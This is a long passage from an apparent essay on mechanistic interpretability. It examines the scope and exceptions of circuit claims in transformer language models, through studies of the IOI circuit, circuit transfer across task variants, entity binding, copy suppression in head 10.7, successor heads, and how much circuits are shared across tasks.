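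A defender of the three-step account could reply that this extra step does nothing on the original prompts, where only one name repeats. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when both names repeat. If researchers could find the signal behind this preference, they could test the reply by removing the signal on the original prompts and checking whether the model's logit difference falls. If it falls, the account is incomplete even for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used to develop it.

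### Are circuit claims anything like laws?

One objection to the comparison is that circuit claims aren't laws. "Ravens are black" covers an entire species, while the IOI claim describes one model with fixed weights. Philosophical work on mechanistic interpretability gives this objection some support. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by its search for explanations that trace the causal steps from input to output, which they distinguish from explanations that appeal to general laws. Williams and colleagues also see the field as a search for mechanisms.

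A circuit claim concerns only one model, which may be a good reason to avoid the word "law". But the claim covers many inputs, so it can still have exceptions. Schurz's ignition key example is about one car, and it still needs the word "normally". Strevens drops the term "law" as too grandiose for many sciences, without changing his account of hedges.

Explanations in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense also have a limited domain. They call an explanation faithful over a distribution of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives match the model's at each layer. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, but an explanation could still pass it on one distribution and fail on another.

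Another objection is that circuit researchers don't need hedges because they can find the exceptions by testing. The precise statistical claims that Earman and colleagues prefer to hedged laws are much easier to establish for a neural network than for an economy. Researchers can define a set of sentences, run the model on a random sample of them and report how often the claim fails. If the claim covers only those sentences, a hedge adds nothing useful.

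Testing is less helpful for inputs nobody thought to include. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, note that exhaustive testing is often infeasible because there are too many possible inputs. For example, when researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests couldn't have predicted this. It became easy to explain and predict once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Kästner and Crook therefore recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out how their parts function together.

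Williams and colleagues similarly recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown, because these can reveal which algorithm a model uses. The DoubleIO prompts are one such case, since researchers can look for the missing step in how heads 7.3 and 7.9 behave on them.

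## When one task covers several mechanisms

Researchers who look for a circuit usually start from a task and assume that the model handles all the task's prompts in the same way. The standard automated search builds in this assumption. It scores every edge on every prompt, averages each edge's scores over the dataset and keeps the edges with the highest averages. If the model used one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, the search would still return a single circuit, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the split.

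### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which a model must track which things belong together. A typical prompt says that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of the model's edges each time. The table gives normalized faithfulness scores.

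| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on addition doesn't work on entity binding, and the circuit found on entity binding doesn't work on addition, so the model probably handles the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit found on both tasks together does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. Someone who saw only the combined circuit's scores might conclude that the two tasks share a mechanism.

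Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score on addition. Addition seems to need far fewer edges than the 5% budget allows, which makes it easy to fit two mechanisms into one circuit.

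Merging doesn't require a balanced mixture. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the mixed circuit scored 88% as high on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. But merging doesn't always happen. When they repeated the addition and entity-binding experiment with plain edge attribution patching, a cruder version of their search method, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

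### Variants of a single task

A dataset for one task could unintentionally mix prompts that rely on different mechanisms, as addition and entity binding do. Rai and colleagues therefore built 32 variants of four tasks. For example, some IOI variants use the passive or add a third person, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They took pairs of variants that differ in one respect, found a circuit on each variant, and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table gives the counts for three models.

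| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three of the seven failures in both directions are between first names and "Person X" labels, one in each model. A fourth, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is between IOI prompts with three people and prompts with an extra filler sentence. The other three are between entity-binding prompts that ask about the last of eight boxes and prompts that ask about an earlier one.

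The last box also produced one of the largest drops. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The first-box circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh boxes, so most of the drop comes at the last box. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results table lists 0.80.)

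In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box. Rai and colleagues count this as successful transfer because they test only for shortfalls, but 1.22 is about as far above the full model's score as 0.80 is below it. In a more extreme case, a circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two. The counts therefore show whether a circuit preserves enough of the behaviour, which it can do without reproducing the model, as S2 hacking has already shown.

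The criterion also treats small and large shortfalls alike. None of the addition circuits fell short by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five addition pairs count as one-way transfer. The 86 one-way results include differences this small as well as the drop to 0.27, so their number isn't a good estimate of how often a task contains two mechanisms.

### Different edges, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues found many different circuits for one task and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their main experiment, a model sees five unrelated words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and should continue with the target. The rule is the same for all words, so they varied only how common the words were.

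They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that sampled from all four. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a method that removes edges one by one as long as the output barely changes. For each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

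The circuits differed by band. Overlap here means the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. However, even the same-band overlap is low, so repeating the search on the same band also changed most of the edges.

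To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped edges by how many of the five conditions the search had selected them in. Edges selected in only one condition couldn't do the task at all on their own. Adding them to the core shared by all five conditions raised accuracy in every band, and the average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where the search had found them. A larger core, made of edges selected in at least three conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuits in every model except the smallest. They use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look specialized but have the same function.

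They also tested the intact models with interchange interventions, copying activations at the final position from one prompt to another, either within a band or across bands. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the bands matched. This is weaker evidence about how the models find the answer, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer.

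### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case in which two mechanisms are known to exist, by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the right answer is a word to copy from the prompt or an entry in a table that the model memorized during training. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling table entries depended on MLP blocks.

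In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that rely on largely separate components. The control doesn't show that it would detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads, which might happen in a pretrained model.

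Statistical power also limits the result. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. It found advantages of 0.016 to 0.029 in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these to their ablation method, because the advantages disappear under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduces the larger models' accuracy to near chance, which leaves little to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage isn't statistically significant, but the estimates for the three largest models are 0.05 to 0.07, higher than with the original method. The data therefore don't rule out a small amount of real specialization.

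The search also made one decision about each edge for all token positions, so it could not distinguish between two bands that used the same edge at different positions. This matters because the IOI circuits for prompts with repeated names had the same heads as the original circuit but covered different token positions. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer between bands, but it used the same kind of search.

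### Source-level and edge-level scores

The evidence for interchangeable circuits depends on testing individual edges. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the search selects three, the source-level test keeps all 200.

The choice between edge-level and source-level tests makes a large difference. In the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 in edge-level tests and 0.51 to 0.99 in source-level tests. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. Source-level scores alone would have made this incomplete core look nearly sufficient. Source-level tests could also hide a difference between two circuits that use the same heads but connect them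 differently.

### When does a different circuit show a different mechanism?

Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence of two mechanisms, since repeated searches on the same kind of input can also produce circuits with low overlap. Failed transfer is better evidence, but it has other explanations.

Circuit size can affect transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer word-frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. By Rai and colleagues' criterion, this could well count as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. Rai and colleagues also consider one-way transfer ambiguous, and they base their case for different mechanisms mainly on the seven pairs that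 failed to transfer in either direction.

Even failure in both directions can come from a fixed circuit size. Suppose 12 edges work together on two kinds of prompt, A and B, and their contributions add up to a score of 1:

| Edges | Contribution of each edge on A | Contribution of each edge on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

If the search can keep only ten edges, it selects edges 1 to 10 on prompt set A and edges 3 to 12 on prompt set B. Each circuit scores 0.98 on its own prompts and 0.70 on the others, so transfer fails in both directions. If the search could keep 12 edges, it would return the same circuit for both sets and transfer would succeed. One could still describe this as two overlapping mechanisms, depending on the level of detail. But one can't tell from the failed transfer alone whether this is the case or the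 model uses entirely separate components.

A circuit's failure at one fixed size is not enough to show that a task involves a separate mechanism. Any circuit becomes the full model once it includes every edge, so every failure disappears at some size. If a failure disappears when the circuit grows slightly, the size limit probably caused it. Rai and colleagues measured scores at ten sizes but counted failures only at the 5% size.

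The search may also be at fault. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit found on subject-first prompts scored 0.89 on prompts with a filler sentence, while the circuit found on those filler prompts scored only 0.56. The search on the filler prompts had therefore missed a much better circuit of the same size. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it measures how much scores vary with the test prompts, not with the prompts used for discovery. However, Rai and colleagues report an overlap of 0.58 between circuits found on two halves of one variant's data, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs that failed both ways. So at least the edges of those pairs differ by more than the search alone would explain.

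A more convincing test would ablate parts of the intact model, as the positive control did. There, ablating the attention heads impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating the MLP blocks did the opposite. For the IOI variants, researchers could ablate the edges found only in the first-name circuit and check whether the model still handles "Person X", then run the reverse test. Backup heads might obscure the result, but a clear difference in both directions would be hard to attribute to the search or the size limit.

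### Three ways to find what is in the box

A circuit can contain several mechanisms, so successful transfer doesn't establish that there is only one. According to Rai and colleagues, entity binding involves three interacting mechanisms where earlier work had identified one circuit. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger describe each mechanism as a small causal model with one intermediate variable.

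Suppose the second item in a prompt is "the tie is in box F" and the question is what box F contains. A positional mechanism stores the place in the list (second) and retrieves the object there. A lexical mechanism stores the box label (F) and retrieves the object paired with it. A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself (tie), which works only if that word appears in the prompt.

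All three give "tie", so correct answers can't distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. Suppose a researcher copies the stored information into a new prompt where the pot is in box F, the fan is in box E, the tie is in box Z, and the egg is in box V. The question in the new prompt is about box V.

| What the copied information contains | Answer after the intervention |
|---|---|
| The second place in the list | Fan |
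| The label F | Pot |
| A pointer to "tie" | Tie |
| Nothing relevant to the choice | Egg |

If several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, the domain can't be divided into prompts that use one and prompts that use another. A claim would have to state how much each mechanism contributes on different prompts. Changes in the mechanisms' relative importance might also explain why circuits transfer less well between distant boxes, though the transfer scores alone don't show this.

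### Addition as a collection of heuristics

A model may use different mechanisms to add different numbers. Rai and colleagues summarize *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) as showing that language models add with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one unified algorithm. For example, one heuristic might favour answers that end in 0 when both numbers do, while another favours answers between 50 and 70 when the numbers fall in certain ranges. Neither would be enough to add 10 and 50, but together they would narrow down the answer. Each heuristic would apply to only some sums, so an account of one would have a much smaller domain than addition as a whole.

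The addition circuits transferred well between variants, but this result is compatible with many narrow mechanisms. The variants changed the wording or the number of terms, and each dataset still contained many different sums, so a search could have collected largely the same heuristics every time. The transfer results therefore show that the circuits work across different wordings. To look for a split between heuristics, researchers would need to find a circuit on one range of numbers and test it on another.

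### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to look for such splits before searching for a circuit. They call the approach data-driven circuit discovery. In the version they tested, it works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
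4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm never saw the task labels. Within a task, the results were less clear. In all seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer both ways, the clusters mostly separated the variants. In four of the seven, circuits from different clusters clearly worked on different variants. Random groups of the same size produced this result in two. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

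To get these results, Rai and colleagues had to supply the correct number of clusters themselves, because an automatic rule for choosing it typically returned ten when there were only two or three variants. The method also relies on the same edge scores as the ordinary search, so any errors in those scores would affect it too.

A cluster is only a list of prompts, so it doesn't define the domain of a claim until somebody works out what the prompts have in common. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to clusters. Sometimes the common feature is obvious. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one cluster contained only questions about the first box and another almost only questions about the last, while questions about the six middle boxes were spread over the remaining clusters. Anyone can check, without running the model, whether a prompt asks about the first box.

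### Combining causal models

Clustering starts from edges and identifies the algorithm afterward. Another approach is to start with several proposed algorithms and find which inputs each explains. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used an early version of this approach to test a hypothesis about how networks judge the relation between two sentences. The method links two examples if interchange interventions between them succeed in both directions, then searches for the largest group in which all examples are linked to each other. The hypothesis holds throughout that group but leaves all the examples outside it unexplained.

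In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pislar, Magliacane and Geiger allow a network to be explained by different algorithms for different inputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers. One causal model adds the first two and then the third, and another starts with the last two. A combined model can use the first for some inputs and the second for others. For the remaining inputs, it maps the input to the output with no intermediate steps.

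The last option, a model with no internal structure, always counts as faithful because it includes no claim about what happens inside the network. A combined model that used it for every input would be perfectly accurate but uninformative, much like a law that holds "unless something interferes". Pislar and colleagues therefore also measure a hypothesis's strength, which is the number of inputs assigned to a causal model with some internal structure.

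Explaining more inputs makes a hypothesis stronger but can make it less accurate. If one algorithm fits 60 of 100 inputs, a second fits 25 others, and neither fits the last 15, a model that combines them can explain 85 inputs without error, while either algorithm alone explains at most 60. Extending the combined model to all 100 inputs would make it stronger but less accurate. In experiments with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and Boolean logic, combined models gave stronger hypotheses at every level of faithfulness.

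A combined model should do somewhat better than a single algorithm, because it can always use that algorithm alone. If researchers choose an algorithm for each input after seeing which one fits, the combined model can't do worse on those inputs. A fairer test would fix the rule for choosing between algorithms and then apply it to new inputs. Entity binding would also be difficult for this approach, since one algorithm per input isn't enough if three mechanisms contribute to the same answer.

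### When the mechanism runs outside its task

A task label can also be too narrow. For example, the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small completes the end year of a war with a number higher than the start year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien described this circuit in *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (2023) and found that it also runs on other kinds of prompt, including some where a higher number is wrong.

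Suppose a prompt gives the year a war ended and has to be completed with the year it began, which is a lower number. If the circuit still favours higher numbers, the model makes a mistake, but the account of the circuit remains correct because the same components are making the same comparison. The claim "these components favour higher numbers" would then have a wider domain than the claim "GPT-2 small gives a valid year", and the circuit would explain the model's errors as well as its correct answers. A dataset of prompts that call for a later year would not include this case.

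## What circuit components do outside the task

The greater-than components make the same comparison on prompts outside their task, but other components may do something different there. Researchers often name a head after the task on which they studied it, and the name can suggest more than their experiments established. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, for example, is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. That label could stand for any of three claims:

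| Claim | Applied to head 10.7 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The head is in the circuit | Ablating it changes the logit difference on IOI prompts | Ablations on IOI prompts |
| The head has a certain role on the task | On IOI prompts, it attends to names and lowers their logits | Its attention and output on IOI prompts |
| That role is what the head does | Its function in GPT-2 small is to lower the logits of names | Its attention and output on all kinds of text |

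Experiments on IOI prompts can show that head 10.7 is in the circuit and what it does there, but not what it does in general. In these prompts, the model is nearly always about to predict a name that has already appeared, so a head that lowers the logits of names would look the same as one that lowers the logit of any word the model is about to repeat.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 mainly lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat, whether or not they are names. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

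1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. At the last token, "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, including "war", more probable.

The same steps explain head 10.7's behaviour on IOI prompts. The name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit. This makes the prediction worse, because the repeated name is the right answer. In ordinary text, though, repeating a word is often a mistake, and on average the head improves the model's predictions. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the next word is "passwords", not a third "Adobe".

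McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of the error it prevents. They counted all three steps as occurring if the same token was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. They found such a token in 80% of the sampled cases.

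They also tested the head's weights across GPT-2 small's whole vocabulary. When the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose logits fell most. When the model is about to predict a token, the head should attend to earlier copies of it, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token attracted more attention than any other. These calculations use idealized inputs, in which each position carries information about only one token. But the logit result was similar on real text, where it held in 78.2% of the cases in which the head attended strongly to a token.

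Many of the tokens that the head fails to suppress are function words such as "of" and "the". The head also often suppresses a close relative of the repeated word, such as "prison" after "prisons", more than the word itself.

### How much of the head's effect this explains

To measure how much copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with a restricted version. It kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each of those tokens' own logits. They then calculated

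$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Each D is an average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The numerator uses the restricted head, and the denominator replaces the head's whole direct effect on the logits with an average. The result was 76.9%, so the restricted head distorted the predictions only 23% as much as removing the direct effect altogether. Other measures gave different figures:

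| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| KL divergence on the 1% of predictions where ablating the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Average change in prediction error | 82% |
| Average size of the change in prediction error, whether up or down | 45% |
| KL divergence when attention depends only on how strongly the model predicts each token | 25% |
| The same, after allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token | 61% |

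The 82% and 45% figures differ because increases and decreases in error partly cancel in the average. Head 10.7 scored highest on the main test, but several other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50%, so some of the 76.9% may not be specific to copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that head 10.7 has other important functions, but they suspect that the lower scores in the last two rows come partly from copy suppression that the stricter test misses. They do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

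The head's direct effect hurt almost as many predictions as it helped. Two other heads, 8.10 and 9.5, hurt most predictions even though their average effect is beneficial. Head 8.10 is one of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit.

Copy suppression also connects findings from different tasks. Earlier researchers had described "anti-induction heads", which suppress the continuation of a repeated sequence. Head 10.7 has the highest score in GPT-2 small both for anti-induction on random tokens and for copy suppression on IOI prompts, so the two task-based names seem to describe one general behaviour.

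The wider account also improves the explanation of the IOI circuit, because it explains an effect that the label "negative name mover" gives no reason to expect. When researchers ablate the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery from this ablation to the two negative heads.

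### Heads with several roles

Copy suppression replaces a narrow description of a head with a broader one, but other heads may need more than one description. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second", and found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

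They then took 128 random passages from the Pythia models' training text and examined where the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B improved the next prediction. They identified four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Succession | Predicting "15" after "14- and" |
| Acronyms | Predicting "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (" |
| Greater-than | Attending to "first" when the next word is "third" |
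| Copying | Attending to an earlier word when the same word comes next |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in prediction error. Acronyms, greater-than and copying together accounted for about 33%, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four categories. A researcher who tested the head only on days and numbers would have found a real role for it but missed most of its useful effect.

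The number of roles depends on how one describes them. Gould and colleagues found that the head's weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so succession and greater-than may be two results of one computation. Acronyms are harder to fit into this description.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated how many attention heads in GPT-2 small do more than one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, corresponds to one recognizable pattern. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features that the weights linked most closely to that head. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

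This estimate is rough because it depends on human judgement and on ten features per head. A person might judge features that suppress "Adobe" and "Beijing" to be unrelated without noticing that both are copy suppression, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if a head had another role that didn't appear among its top ten features.

Kissane and colleagues checked head 10.2 without using the autoencoder. The head seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. They built prompts for each behaviour and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 impaired each behaviour more than ablating any other head in the layer. It is also a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, so current evidence suggests it has at least three roles.

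### Heads shared between tasks

A head can also have a similar role in several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects, using the larger GPT-2 Medium. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. A solved example comes first so that the model replies with a colour.

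Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) appear in both. Most of the heads that copy a name in IOI copy a colour here, so "name mover" is too narrow a label for them. The main difference is that three other heads, called content gatherers, replace the inhibition heads and direct the movers towards the object in the question instead of away from a repeated name.

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help. GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours:

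| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the effect on the movers, because the intervention relied on the researchers' knowledge of which colours were wrong. As with S2 hacking, this supplied much of the answer. After the intervention, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So the connection from the inhibition heads to the movers works for colours as well as names, even though the model doesn't use it well without the intervention.

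Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that both require copying a word from a list, so their result doesn't show that circuits overlap in general. They note that the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small have essentially no heads in common. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts had some of the same effects on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might process the evidence or only the answer. The paper cautions against assuming either that heads will be reused in a new setting or that they won't.

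### Consistent but not specific

Two tasks may share components because they share an algorithm, or because every task needs those components. Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

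For each task and model, they proceeded as follows:

1. Score every head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts, and keep the top 10% for each prompt.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits.
3. Set the circuit's activations to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts.
4. Do the same with the circuits of the other five tasks.

They repeated all of this with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and blocks. They scored the neurons with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, and with RelP, which estimates importance by a different backward calculation.

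If S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, their measure of consistency is

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

This is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit. The specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta(A, A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta(A, B)$$

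For example, suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition.

Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set containing the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of the random set, divided by the model's original accuracy.

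| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap | Average necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 0.56 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 0.49 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 0.50 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts, but performance on a task drops about as much when another task's circuit is ablated as when its own is. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but the neurons that recur across prompts make up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The overall pattern was the same with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, and with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, which behaved much like neurons.

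MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit for one prompt can include about 24 components, of which 20 to 24 on average were MLP blocks. The circuits for every task therefore contained most of the model's MLP blocks, and removing that many would probably break any task. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains only attention heads, so the small gap doesn't show that its 26 heads are equally unspecific.

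However, shared MLP blocks can't be the whole explanation. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

The average gaps also hide differences between models. Under RelP, the gap was about 13 points in both Gemma models but close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models. RelP's small average gap is harder to interpret because its circuits had low necessity, and a circuit that barely matters more than a random set can't be very specific. The scoring method also affected which components were in the circuit. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

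IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, since ablating its shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 256 autoencoder features that recurred across IOI prompts also had no effect on accuracy, but ablating the most important features for each prompt reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the prompt template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. This may also explain the neuron result.

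In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads, 15.18, directs 47% of its attention to the names in IOI prompts and 34% to the digits in addition prompts. Someone who studied only IOI might reasonably have called it a name head. Li and Subramani suggest that such general-purpose components may help the model handle new tasks. They didn't test models above 4 billion parameters, which might have more specialized circuits, or tasks that require several steps.

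### Does a second role refute the first?

A part can have different roles in different contexts. The pancreas, for instance, releases digestive enzymes into the gut and insulin into the blood. A physiologist can correctly explain how the enzymes break down food without mentioning insulin. Similarly, if head 10.2 copies digits in one text and completes web addresses in another, it can still act as a backup name mover on IOI prompts, but moving names isn't its only role.

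This defence requires the account to specify its context, and evidence from other contexts can still correct the account. Head 10.7 does attend to names and lower their logits on IOI prompts. But this description suggests that the head responds to names as such, whereas copy suppression implies that it responds to what the model is about to predict. The two descriptions imply different results when researchers ablate the name movers. An account can therefore describe a head's output on the task correctly and still be wrong about what causes that output.

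Even within the task, a role may depend on wording that never varied. Kissane and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's position signal, whose form Wang and colleagues had left open, mostly indicates whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". They replaced the output of two attention layers, at the subject's second mention, with the output from other prompts:

| How the other prompts differed | Logit difference retained |
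|---|---|
| Different names and extra text in two places, but the same order around "and" | 93% |
| "Alongside" instead of "and" | 43% |

The percentages are relative to setting the same outputs to zero. A claim that these heads track the repeated name's position in general would be too broad even without the evidence from text unrelated to IOI.

Two roles can also overlap in one prompt. Gould and colleagues point out that "the First Limited Corporation" could be followed by either "Second" or "FLC", so both succession and acronyms are relevant. An account of only one role might make the wrong prediction on such text. The physiology analogy works best when the contexts are easy to tell apart.

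### What the task account leaves out

Researchers can't use an account restricted to one task to predict what a component does on other text. Knowing that head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" on IOI prompts doesn't help predict what it will do after "All's fair in love and". That prediction requires either a broader description, such as copy suppression, or a list of the head's roles and the conditions for each. It also helps to know how much each role matters. For example, the 38.2% figure for succession would be a useful warning to anyone predicting the successor head's effect on ordinary text.

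A component's other roles matter more when someone edits the model, because changing the component's weights affects every role that depends on them. For example, someone who wanted GPT-2 small to do better on IOI might delete head 10.7, which lowers the correct answer's logit. But the head also reduces the model's error on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that removing its direct effect was enough to turn the model from overconfident to underconfident overall.

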